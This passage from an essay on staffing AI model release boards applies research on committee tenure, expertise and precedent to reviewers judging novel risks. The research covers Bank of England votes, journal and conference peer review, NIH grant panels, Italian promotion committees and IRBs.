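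On a release board, a newcomer might present an odd test result as a grave danger. A veteran who had approved three earlier models with the same result would have a reason to play it down, because objecting to the fourth would cast doubt on those approvals. But the theory predicts that reviewers will stick to their past positions, so a veteran known for objecting would have the same reason to keep objecting. On a board that approves most of what it reviews, this motive would more often lead veterans to clear unsafe models than to block safe ones.

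A veteran guarding a reputation may be worried about the new model and say nothing, whereas the veteran in the calculation about the 60 releases really believes the model is probably safe. Letting members give their first opinions anonymously would help the worried veteran speak up but would do nothing for the sincere one, who needs a better argument about why the old cases don't apply. A board could find out which problem it has by collecting private estimates before a meeting and comparing them with what members then say aloud.

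### Newcomers and veterans at the Bank of England

The best available test of how reputation and tenure interact comes from central banking. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee vote on the UK's interest rate, and the Bank publishes each member's vote. In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2016) studied 1,246 of these votes from 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. They counted members as veterans after 18 meetings, half the usual three-year term. They controlled for each member's general leanings and the economic conditions at each meeting, so the results can't arise merely because tougher members left early or because veterans happened to vote in easier times.

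After becoming veterans, members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher of the two rates under discussion. Most of the change came after the first year, and later years added little. Hansen and McMahon then used a statistical model to separate two possible reasons, a better reading of the economy and a different standard of proof. Newcomers on average voted for the higher rate when the odds that the economy needed it were at least 0.87 to 1, a probability of roughly 47%. Veterans required odds of 3.17 to 1, or roughly 76%. With tenure, members wanted more evidence before they acted against inflation, but they apparently became little better at reading the economy.

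Hansen and McMahon explain the shift as signalling. If the public believes that a new member will be tough on inflation, it expects lower inflation, which makes inflation easier to control. New members therefore vote for higher rates than they would otherwise choose, and later relax. Members who were more tolerant of inflation changed more, as this explanation predicts. Ambition seems a less likely cause, because members with different career backgrounds and later careers all shifted in the same direction, and their votes didn't change noticeably towards the end of a term. The working-paper version, *First impressions matter* (2011), also rejects the idea that members had simply grown more confident in their private information.

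This study only partly supports Prendergast and Stole. Reputation does seem to change how newcomers vote, but it is a reputation for toughness, not for learning fast. Veterans were also 16 percentage points more likely than newcomers to dissent from the majority, whereas newcomers who exaggerated their own information would presumably have dissented more often. The study didn't directly test whether veterans respond less to new evidence, so that part of the theory remains open.

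Veterans might also dissent more because they have stopped deferring to the chair. Other economists found a similar pattern at the US Federal Reserve, where the heads of the regional banks moved away from the chair's position late in their tenure. Hansen and McMahon accept that this may play some part in London, but they doubt it is the main cause, since the Bank of England encourages members to vote for their own view and the change came early. A new member of a release board, sitting among vice-presidents, might well feel the same pressure to defer.

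The newcomers' toughness reduced mistakes in Hansen and McMahon's simulations. A committee whose new members signalled made an average of 4.0 wrong decisions over five years, compared with 6.3 for one whose members all voted like veterans. The two economists suggest that new financial regulators could also discourage risky behaviour by being strict early on. A new release reviewer might have a similar effect if staff prepared stronger safeguards because they expected a tough review. But the labs don't publish how individual reviewers vote, so only colleagues and the staff under review would see that toughness.

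The benefit also depended on which way members already leaned. At the Bank of England, outside members tended to be too soft on inflation, and signalling brought them closer to neutral. Members who worked for the Bank were already tough, and signalling made them tougher than they should have been. The gain outweighed the loss because the outside members read the economy less accurately, so their leanings had more effect on their votes. On a release board whose newcomers already tended to overestimate danger, extra toughness at the start could produce more false vetoes.

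### Status as a guide to accuracy

Companies can't easily test how good somebody is at foreseeing a new kind of harm, so they tend to pick people with impressive careers. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts with higher standing are more accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and the control of animal and plant diseases, ranging from near-beginners to people with fifty years of experience. After short introductions, the participants scored one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions in their field. They then estimated five to ten facts that the researchers could check, such as the results of unpublished experiments.

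The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Self-ratings and ratings by others had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants had never met. The ratings were also fairly closely related to years of experience, but they were a poor guide to accuracy. Correlations between ratings and accuracy, where a positive number means that higher-rated experts did better, ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 for the first answers. They ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 for the second answers, which people gave after seeing the group's estimates and, in most cases, discussing them. None of these correlations with accuracy was statistically significant.

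This is weaker evidence against senior experts than it may sound. The workshops had 13 to 25 participants, and in a group of 20 a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. One workshop of that size had a correlation of 0.441. In four of the six workshops, the higher-rated experts were somewhat more accurate on the second set of answers, and in the other two, rating and accuracy were almost unrelated. The results rule out status as a reliable guide, though it may still be slightly useful. The questions also had known answers, while a release board has to judge harms that have never happened.

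One workshop, on frog biology and ecology, counts against the idea that veterans are stubborn. The higher-rated experts did slightly worse than the others at first. They did better in the second round, mainly because several of the most experienced people improved a great deal after clarifying what the questions meant and considering other opinions. Both sets of answers were private, so they could change their minds without losing standing among their peers. Prendergast and Stole's theory suggests that veterans would be more flexible in private than in an open meeting, although Burgman and colleagues didn't test that comparison.

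### What happens to reviewers over the years

Burgman and colleagues compared different people at one point in time, whereas Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch followed the same reviewers for up to 14 years at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 1994 and 2008, its editors rated nearly 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 people on a five-point scale. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) summarises the results, reporting that scores fell by an average of 0.04 points a year. About 92% of reviewers got worse, and even the best lost about 0.03 points a year. The journal's overall standard stayed level because new recruits scored higher than the people who had left.

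But the decline was very slow. According to passages of the paper quoted in Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010), earlier work had shown that editors notice a difference of about half a point. The average reviewer would take 12.5 years to fall that far, and the fastest-declining one 3.2 years. At the average rate, a release board member's score would fall by about a tenth of a point in three years, too little for anyone to notice. These figures are compatible with Callaham's earlier statement in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007) that good reviewers on average stay good for many years, though a modest proportion deteriorate.

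The ratings may also miss what matters most, which is whether the reviewer's verdict was right. Readers who commented on Davis's article objected that the editors were scoring helpfulness instead, so a brilliant senior scientist who correctly dismissed a bad paper in two lines would get a low mark. Davis replied that helping the author and helping the editor decide are both reasonable measures of a review. On a release board, a two-line objection could be correct but of little use, since staff would have nothing specific to fix and executives might find it easy to overrule.

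Callaham and McCulloch suggest several causes, including ageing, outdated knowledge, a tendency to decide too soon, and competing demands on senior people's time. Davis and Callaham both find loss of motivation more convincing than mental decline. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, Callaham admitted to no longer being willing to explain every concern in as much detail as before, and added that "many manuscripts also fall into predictable and easily recognizable categories". For routine papers, sorting by category saves time and probably does little harm. It goes wrong when a risk is novel, because a bored reviewer may put a new model in a familiar category before looking closely enough to see how it differs.

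A smaller study at the same kind of journal suggests that recent training matters. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared 306 experienced reviewers using ratings of 2,856 reviews. Academic rank didn't predict review quality, and neither did formal training in statistics or in appraising research. According to *PLoS Medicine*'s editors, in *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), the only predictors of quality were having finished training less than ten years earlier and working in a teaching hospital. Recently trained reviewers may know newer methods, or they may just try harder. In AI, where test methods change within months, training would probably go out of date in less than ten years.

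### Novices at a machine-learning conference

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, that shows how well beginners can do when they are carefully chosen and supported. The researchers invited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, to write a trial review of one paper. From 134 reviews, they picked the 52 people whose work most impressed the papers' authors and other experts. Most of the 52 would not have met the conference's normal requirements for reviewers. Each then reviewed three real submissions, with a senior researcher available to answer questions.

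Senior members of the programme committee, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, rated about three quarters of the reviews on a scale from 1 to 3. The novices averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers 2.08. The novices wrote much longer reviews and revised them more often after the authors replied, in 61% of cases compared with 43% for the regular reviewers.

The 52 reviewers had several advantages besides being new. They had passed a test that the regular reviewers didn't take, they handled three papers each instead of more than five, and their papers matched their interests better. They may also have tried harder because it was their first time, or because they knew they were part of an experiment. An analysis of another conference, NeurIPS 2020, found that first-time reviewers also wrote somewhat better reviews than people who had reviewed for major conferences before. Stelmakh and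 colleagues point out that the gap at ICML was considerably larger, so the selection and mentoring probably contributed.

Within the regular pool, seniority, if anything, helped. The conference's organisers had invited about two thirds of these reviewers for their experience, past performance or a personal recommendation. The rest had volunteered and were mostly early in their careers. The invited reviewers scored 2.11 for quality and the volunteers 2.02. The invited reviewers also revised their reviews more often after hearing from the authors, 47% of the time against 34%. This suggests that senior people are not generally unwilling to reconsider, though a revised text doesn't always mean a changed opinion. A lab that replaced its veterans with whichever junior staff volunteered would have little reason to expect the results that the 52 achieved.

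The younger reviewers weren't harsher either, despite their reputation. On a six-point scale, the volunteers gave papers slightly higher scores than the invited group did, and the 52 novices didn't differ clearly from either. If the same held on a release board, adding junior people would not by itself make the board stricter. Worryingly, the novices rated their own expertise lower than the regular reviewers rated theirs, yet felt just as confident in their verdicts, so confidence is a poor guide to skill among junior reviewers as well as senior ones.

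Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could check technical details, such as proofs, while senior reviewers judge a paper's wider importance. On a release board, junior members might go through the test results line by line, and veterans would decide how the new model compares with earlier ones. The juniors' role looks sensible, but the veterans would be making that comparison alone, and it is the judgement on which having seen 60 harmless releases is most likely to mislead them.

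## How grant reviewers treat new ideas in fields they know well

The veteran who has seen 60 harmless releases has to decide how closely an unfamiliar model resembles the earlier ones. Scientists who review grant applications face a similar problem many thousands of times a year, because they use their knowledge of past research to judge research that nobody has done yet. Economists have studied these decisions to learn how reviewers treat new ideas and whether working in the same field helps them judge applications. Most of these studies measure knowledge of a subject, which often comes with seniority or long tenure but isn't the same as either.

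### How a study section works

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, sends most applications for its main research grant to study sections, panels of working scientists that each cover one area of medicine or biology. About 180 of these panels each met three times a year and considered 40 to 80 applications per meeting, according to Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), a draft of a paper published four years later. A panel had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary members whom the NIH called in as needed.

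*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how an NIH panel scored grant applications. Before the meeting, two to five members with relevant expertise read an application closely. They scored the importance of the problem, the originality of the idea, the method, the investigator and the institution from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and also gave the application an overall score. After a discussion, the other members gave overall scores too. The NIH averaged the overall scores and funded applications in order until the money ran out, making exceptions about 5% of the time.

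A new idea could gain marks for originality but lose them for method, because nobody had shown that it would work. Panels also dropped the weakest third to half of applications without discussing them, according to Li, and more than 80% of applicants were eventually rejected. With so little funding available, an idea that reviewers merely doubted was likely to be rejected.

### A grant competition run as an experiment

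It is hard to tell from NIH study sections whether specialists score applications more harshly, because the NIH deliberately gives applications to specialists. If specialists give lower scores, they may be getting weaker applications. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by helping a US medical school run a grant competition that randomly assigned reviewers to applications.

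The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces the body's hormones, and offered $2,500 for each of the 12 best. It received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. The researchers invited equal numbers of senior and junior faculty to evaluate the proposals, and 142 accepted. Some of those invited had published on these diseases and others had not. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, giving 2,130 scores in total. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

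The researchers measured how close each proposal was to each evaluator's past work. A librarian described each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers, and the researchers compared these with the terms attached to the evaluator's publications. They treated each set of terms as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every term in the vocabulary. A smaller angle between two arrows meant a closer match.

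The researchers measured a proposal's raw novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research. A proposal with 12 terms has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 6 of them were new, its raw novelty would be about 9%. A proposal could therefore be very novel and still be close to an evaluator's work, for example if it combined a disease and a technique that the evaluator had studied separately.

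Evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own work about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones, or 0.9 points lower after Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for each evaluator's overall strictness. Because the researchers had assigned proposals to evaluators at random, they could conclude that closeness caused the lower scores. The effect grew steadily with closeness and appeared in most evaluators.

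The penalty for novelty was larger but less certain. Among 689 pairs involving the school's own applicants, for whom the researchers had better data, a straight-line estimate put the most novel proposals about 2.7 points below the least novel. But scores actually rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), expressed the penalty as a loss of about 7 places out of 150 for each standard deviation of extra novelty, which is easier to picture but leaves out the initial rise in scores. It also found that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

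Nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random, so the most novel ideas may have been worse. The researchers controlled for topic, length, and the applicants' publications and citations, but they had no independent measure of how good each idea was. They accept that very novel research may have poorer prospects on average, in which case at least some of the penalty would be deserved.

### Why specialists gave lower scores

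Boudreau and colleagues think the specialists noticed more flaws. Anyone can see that a new test for diabetes would be valuable if it worked, but a specialist may also know that a similar test failed in two earlier trials. The researchers attribute the novelty penalty to evaluators misreading ideas that don't fit their field, because knowledge that serves people well inside a field can mislead them outside it. Close and distant evaluators seemed to mark novel ideas down by similar amounts, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

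Evaluators showed little sign of self-interest. If they had wanted to hold back rivals, they would likely have been especially hard on proposals very close to their own work, but they weren't.

Closeness to a topic is different from seniority, since a junior researcher may know one hormone better than a famous professor who has never worked on it. The researchers had recruited both junior and senior evaluators, so they could test whether closeness affected the two groups differently. Among the 689 pairs, closeness made a difference of about 1.9 points for junior evaluators and 1.4 for senior ones. The gap between the groups was far from statistically significant, and the margin of error was so wide that closeness could have had almost no effect on senior evaluators or an effect 50% larger than on junior ones. The published tests don't compare how the two groups treated novelty, which would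 have been more useful for deciding whether senior people belong on a release board.

If specialists do see more flaws, they should be valuable to a release board examining a safeguards report, but they may not be when the board faces a hazard unlike any they have studied.

### Knowledge and favouritism at the NIH

The medical school's evaluators worked alone and didn't know whose ideas they were scoring. Members of real study sections know the applicants' names, and they may want their own fields to do well. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that such reviewers were both better informed about work in their own area and more biased towards it.

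The details of the method come from Li's 2013 draft, which covered almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Simply comparing applicants who had many related reviewers with those who had few would be misleading. Scientists tend to cite good work, so applicants with many related reviewers would probably do well even on a fair panel.

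Comparing permanent and temporary panel members helps separate reviewers' influence from applicants' quality. The two groups had similar scientific records, but permanent members had more influence. Two applicants at the same meeting might each have been cited by two panel members, both permanent for the first applicant, but one permanent and one temporary for the second. The applicants should be about equally good on average, so if the first does better, the likely reason is that the reviewers who know that applicant's work have more influence.

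Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications, not only funded ones. Many applicants had nearly finished the research before they applied, so they often published it even without the grant. Li matched each application to papers by the same person on the same subject that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them, then counted those papers and their citations.

These measures made it possible to separate favouritism from knowledge. Favouritism would help related applicants whether their work was good or bad, whereas better knowledge would help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones. Li found both effects:

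| What Li measured in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality |
| Knowledge | Panels' decisions tracked quality over 50% more closely when at least one permanent member was related |
| Net effect | Treating related applicants as strangers would lower the quality of funded research by 2–3% |

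The published paper reached a similar conclusion, estimating that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The advantage of including them is small, and Li describes the benefits of expertise as only "weakly" outweighing the harm from bias.

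Li compared permanent with temporary members because they differ in influence. The study didn't measure the effect of tenure, since it didn't test whether people judge better or worse in their fourth year on a panel than in their first.

The study is also of little use for judging how reviewers treat novel ideas, because it measures quality by papers that appeared soon after the review and how often other scientists cited them. Work that follows a field's current direction may do well on those measures, while a strange idea whose value takes ten years to become clear would do badly. Reviewers with conventional tastes could therefore look like excellent judges.

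### When biased advice is worth following

Li's draft models mathematically why a panel would listen to a reviewer it knows to be biased. The panel can't see an application's quality, so it depends on a reviewer who has better information but gets extra satisfaction, *B*, whenever the reviewer's own field wins money. The panel wants to fund an application only if its expected quality is above *U*, the value of the best alternative use of the money, but the reviewer will recommend it whenever that quality is above *U* − *B*.

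Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and *U* is 60. A reviewer with a bias of 10 recommends everything above 50. The panel knows that some of these applications fall short of 60, but their average quality is 75, so it does better to follow the advice. This remains true until the bias reaches 40, when the reviewer recommends everything above 20 and the average quality of the recommended applications falls to 60. If the bias is any higher, the panel ignores the advice and funds nothing in the reviewer's field.

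In this model, an expert can be quite biased and still be useful. But the worst possible grant in the example is worth 0 and wastes a limited amount of money, while a release can do far more damage. Suppose the reviewer advises a release board instead, and the average release they recommend is worth 75 points before counting disasters, but 1 in 100 causes a disaster that loses 10,000 points. Disasters then subtract an average of 100 points per release, so following the advice does more harm than good. A release board therefore can't assume that biased insiders are worth listening to just because they are for a study section, even if they know just as much. It needs to know how often their bias leads them to clear unsafe releases and how much harm those releases do.

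### Harsh about the subject, kind to the person

Specialists at the medical school gave lower scores to proposals in their own field, but specialists at the NIH favoured applicants whose work was related to theirs. Boudreau and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the applications together.

Knowing the applicants' names is probably not the whole explanation. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, studied 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications. These reviewers could see who had applied, and they rated their own expertise on each subject. The more expert they considered themselves, the harsher they tended to be, just as at the medical school. The seniority of reviewers and applicants could also alter this relationship, so the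 researchers suspected that social networks subtly influenced scores.

The studies' findings may also differ because they measured closeness differently. The medical school study and the one by Gallo and colleagues counted reviewers as close if they knew the subject. Li's study counted them as close if they had cited the applicant, and people mostly cite work they find useful. A reviewer could easily be demanding about a subject in general but generous to applicants who share their approach to it.

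*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) suggests that specialists can be too harsh or too generous, depending on the proposal. The study examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. It used language models to compare each proposal with the reviewer's earlier publications, then followed the funded projects for at least five years. Only specialists' scores predicted how many papers and citations a project would produce. Specialists also had more influence on which projects were funded.

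But the specialists' bad scores were usually right, while their very good scores were often badly wrong. A taste for novel research didn't seem to explain the overly high scores. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overrate the importance of their own field, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, or deliberately promote weak projects in their area, but they didn't test these explanations. The foundation had not assigned reviewers at random, and the researchers could see results only for funded projects, so they had to correct for this statistically.

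If the same pattern held on a release board, a specialist's objection would deserve more trust than a specialist's reassurance. But it may not hold there, because specialists have seen many projects fail by producing few papers, while none of them has seen a novel risk before.

### Reviewers and risk

In grant review, "risk" usually means the chance that a project will fail, and a cautious reviewer prefers safe projects. An experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gives little support to the idea that funders would get bolder decisions by choosing reviewers who are more comfortable with uncertainty.

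In one study, 605 people with experience of NIH-style reviews scored two proposals from short summaries, as if another panel member had just presented them. One summary described a project without weaknesses. The other described a project with a weakness randomly assigned to the method, the investigator or both. These risks predicted the scores more strongly than the proposals' strengths did. Reviewers who described themselves as lenient gave better scores, but reviewers' tolerance for risk made no difference.

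The evidence on risk tolerance is fairly weak. Gallo and Schmaling measured it with a personality questionnaire about openness to new experiences, which is not quite the same as willingness to risk public money. Fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey. Because the summaries described the projects as similarly novel, the experiment tested how reviewers react to weaknesses, not to new ideas.

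One of the experiment's lesser results may be more useful for AI. Knowing how closely a proposal resembled the reviewers' own research did not help predict their scores. This fits the theory that specialists are harsher because they see more flaws, since everyone read the same short summary, which gave specialists nothing further to find. Similarly, if directors on a release board see only a staff-written summary, a director with thirty years in the field may notice little more than a director with none.

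### Disagreement as a signal

Some reviewers may love a new idea that others consider nonsense. The NIH ranks applications by their average score, so it ignores the difference between a proposal that everyone finds fairly good and one that divides the panel. Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists would also ignore this difference.

In one experiment, biomedical researchers with NIH funding saw four real project summaries at a time, each with 30 invented review scores, and chose which projects they would fund first. Lower scores are better on the NIH scale. On average, the researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points worse if the variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread, was 1 higher. Suppose every reviewer gives project A a 3, while half give project B a 1 and half give it a 5. Both average 3, but B has a variance of 4, so the researchers would treat it roughly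 like a project with an average of 2.6.

The closer a project was to a scientist's own field, the more strongly the scientist preferred divided reviewer scores. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to see projects from inside or outside their specialty. The result counts against the view that specialists always want safe, conventional work in their own area. Using the specialists' preferences instead of a simple average would change the decision on about 10% of projects. When budgets were cut, however, scientists were quicker to drop projects that had divided reviewers.

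The study doesn't show that divisive projects turn out better, because nobody carried them out. Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators at the medical school gave highly novel proposals lower scores but disagreed no more about them than about others. A rule that rewarded disagreement would therefore have done little to help novel ideas. A release board could likewise overlook a novel hazard because every member agrees that it is unlikely.

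Respect for minority opinion might lead a funder to take a chance on a project that only two reviewers love. On a release board, it would favor caution, because alarm from two members would be a reason to wait even if the rest were not alarmed.

### Distinguished reviewers

*Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) offers evidence about the strength of reviewers' publication records, which is closer to seniority. Academics in Italy need a national qualification before a public university can promote them to associate or full professor. Committees of five full professors, drawn at random from volunteers in each field, award it. By chance, some committees have members with much stronger publication records than others.

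Committees with better-published members were stricter. Replacing an average member with one whose record was one standard deviation stronger cut a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 37%. These committees also chose better, since the candidates they approved later received more citations and those they rejected received fewer. If the committees had only been stricter, the rejected candidates should also have received more citations, because more good candidates would have been among them.

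This result is more favorable to distinguished reviewers than the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, where status was a poor guide to accuracy. It also seems to conflict with Franzoni and colleagues, who found that reviewers with papers in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on grant decisions but were no better at predicting results. A difference in the tasks may explain this. The Italian professors judged academics in their own discipline, partly on their publications, which successful researchers understand well. Predicting the results of a particular experiment requires detailed knowledge of its subject, which fame in another area doesn't provide. A release board judging an unfamiliar model seems closer to predicting an experiment's results than to judging academics in its own field.

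All the Italian evaluators were already full professors, so the study compares more and less accomplished senior people, not senior people with junior ones. Serving on a committee reduced evaluators' publications by about a fifth of a typical year's output, and it discouraged the most accomplished evaluators from volunteering again more than it discouraged the others. This suggests that a reviewing body can lose its best members, and that those who stay for a long time may be the ones with less research to give up.

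### Fields after the death of a leader

The studies of panels include only the ideas that people submit. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for ideas that people had not submitted. They followed life-science fields after 452 eminent researchers died while still active. The dead researchers' collaborators published less in these fields, while other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

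Very few of the eminent scientists were editing journals or sitting on study sections when they died, so the economists attributed little of the change to the scientists themselves having rejected rivals' papers and grant applications. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Formal gatekeeping by the leader's allies mattered more, since fewer outsiders entered fields where the leader's close collaborators held such posts.

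Something similar could happen inside an AI company. A junior researcher may never write up a hazard because they expect, perhaps wrongly, that a co-founder will dismiss it. The release board's records could then show that it fairly considered every objection it received, even though the most unusual objections never reached it.

### What an insider brings to a release board

Studies of grant review give a release board good reason to include insiders who know the subject. Insiders are likely to find more flaws, and their judgements contain information that outsiders' judgements lack. Li's results suggest that a panel without insiders would judge more fairly but slightly less well.

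But insiders at an AI company have stronger reasons to be partial than members of a study section. An NIH reviewer who helps a related applicant gains, at most, some attention for a shared field. Helen Marsh, the invented vice-president with nine years at her company, would be judging a product that affects her salary, her shares and her colleagues' work. Those interests could easily cancel the small net benefit that Li found, though no one has measured that benefit on a release board.

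Reviewers can also favor a particular subject. Li quotes an NIH reviewer who joked about the attitude that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". On a release board, a hacking specialist might pay too much attention to hacking and too little to everything else. This could be useful for well-known dangers, because each would have someone on the board who understood it and cared about it. But a novel risk may fall outside every member's field, leaving nobody with both the knowledge to assess it and a personal interest in raising it.

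## How ethics boards turn past decisions into the standard for new ones

When a risk falls outside every member's field, the easiest way for a board to judge it is to look for the most similar case it has already decided. Ethics boards at American hospitals and universities have worked this way for decades. Most medical research on human subjects, and much social research, needs approval from one of these institutional review boards (IRBs) before it starts. An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and the institution's managers can't overrule a refusal. This gives it more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive may reject. IRBs are also easier to study, because some have let researchers record their meetings.

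### Who must sit on an IRB

The Code of Federal Regulations' section *IRB membership* (2020) requires a board to have at least five members, with varying backgrounds and enough expertise to review the research its institution commonly does. At least one must be a scientist, one a nonscientist and one a person with no other tie to the institution (Office of Research Integrity, *Human Subjects Brief History*). One person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider (Klitzman, 2012, *Institutional Review Board Community Members*). A board of four of the institution's own scientists and one retired schoolteacher from outside it would therefore meet the minimum.

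The regulations don't limit how long anyone may serve, so each institution sets its own terms. Members at Northwestern University serve for three years and can renew for as long as they wish (*IRB membership and operations*, 2025). Brazil's national rules also allow long service. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, a survey of 84 committee chairs, describes long service as a possible advantage because experienced members work faster.

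Relias Media's *Meeting management ABCs from an expert IRB chair* profiles Peter Iafrate of the University of Florida, who had been an IRB member for 32 years and a chair for 20, and had run about 750 meetings. The article also describes a 22-person board on which four members had served more than 15 years and about 60% had served less than two, a split that an average would hide. About 13 members were still learning the job, and most of the board's first-hand memory of ten years earlier must have come from a handful of people.

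### How an old case settles a new one

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), the sociologist Laura Stark argues that institutional review boards (IRBs) settle new cases by relying on "local precedents", their own earlier decisions. An old case can guide a board's decision about a particular study in a way that the federal requirement to weigh risks against benefits can't. Stark observed and recorded the meetings of three IRBs and interviewed a national sample of IRB chairs.

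Suppose a researcher wants to interview teenagers about drug use without telling their parents. A member who has served for nine years remembers that the board once allowed similar interviews about drinking, provided a counsellor was on call. The others agree that the studies are alike and approve the new one on the same condition. The board will then have two precedents for the next study of teenagers, although nobody has checked whether any teenager ever called the counsellor. At another university, a father complained about the first such study, and the board there has required parents' permission ever since. The two boards follow the same federal rules but reach opposite decisions because each follows its own precedents.

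Stark sent 18 IRBs the same invented proposal for a study of whether employers screen former convicts differently by race. The boards' responses were "very different", according to an interview with Stark in Inside Higher Ed. Stark attributes the differences to the cases each board had handled before.

But the experiment can't rule out that the answers depended on which members were in the room, because each board answered only once. Klitzman, a psychiatrist who has interviewed dozens of IRB leaders, found that decisions can vary even within one board. *Central IRBs*, an article on that research, reports his view that most inconsistency comes from individual members' opinions. *Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022) gives an example that would fit this view. Some boards came to call a certain demand "the Smith criterion" because they made it only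 when Dr. Smith attended. A board that followed its own precedents would have made the demand in Smith's absence too.

Each explanation could be true of some decisions. A board may agree on how to handle consent forms, which come up at every meeting, and leave rarer questions to whichever member cares about them. A novel risk is likely to be one of the rarer questions, so the board's answer could depend on who attends the meeting.

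Stark's account also doesn't single out long-serving members. They are likely to remember old cases, but an IRB's paid administrators can remember them too. Before submitting research to the boards at Princeton and the National Institutes of Health, Stark talked to their administrators, who could predict which concerns each board would and wouldn't have. A precedent can therefore stay in use after every member who voted for it has left the board.

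Applicants also help to choose the precedents. Stark advises researchers to cite similar studies in their applications to show that their methods and subjects are "not unprecedented". This is sensible advice, and it gives the board useful information. But researchers who follow it will naturally cite studies that boards approved, so board members have to raise any less favorable comparisons they know of.

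### When a likeness is only superficial

Precedent lets a board review far more studies than it could if it had to reason from first principles every time. It also protects applicants from arbitrary treatment and preserves lessons the institution may have learned painfully. If a study harmed somebody because nobody had planned for a bad reaction to a drug, members who joined years later can still benefit from the rule that followed.

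Past decisions can mislead a board when a new study resembles an old one in ways that have little to do with its risks. In the early years of genetic research, a board might have treated a study of people's genomes as one more study that took blood samples. Drawing the blood was no more dangerous than before, but the results could reveal a participant's risk of an incurable disease, as well as information about siblings who had not agreed to take part. The geneticist Sara Huston saw boards disagree about which results researchers should give back to participants. In *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit*, she says that with a novel study "old guidelines are hard to fit into new questions".

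A board can't solve this by becoming more consistent. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes such decisions. Following a fixed procedure guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant facts, while using discretion lets people consider those facts but makes their decisions inconsistent. The drawback of a fixed procedure is especially serious for a novel risk, because the most important fact is likely to be one that no earlier procedure mentions.

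American regulators have responded to inconsistency between boards by having fewer boards review each study. The National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies* explains that when a study ran at several sites, each site's IRB used to review it separately. Now a single IRB has to review most federally funded multisite studies. This prevents boards from reaching conflicting decisions about the same study, but it also means that one board's misleading precedent can affect every site. Several boards with different histories might have disagreed for poor reasons, but one of them might have noticed a hazard that the precedent led the single board to overlook.

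Boards could also write their precedents down. Some IRBs consult earlier decisions informally, but structured systems for doing so are rare, according to *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, which reports a pilot of one. The team concluded that boards would need to write summaries while they were reviewing a study, as Holly Fernandez Lynch explains in *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*. Boards would then need to make the summaries searchable. If a summary included the reason for a decision, a new member could check whether the decision applies to a new case without relying on a veteran's memory. A summary that recorded only the outcome could make a weak precedent look official.

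### Who speaks at the meetings

Recordings of IRB meetings suggest that a few people do most of the talking. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) studied meetings at eight of the 25 American academic medical centres with the most NIH funding. The chair and the primary reviewer, the member assigned to read an application most closely, contributed substantially to the discussions, while the other members contributed little. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, committee members also described their chairs as influential, and some thought that a member's background and experience affected how that member approached a study.

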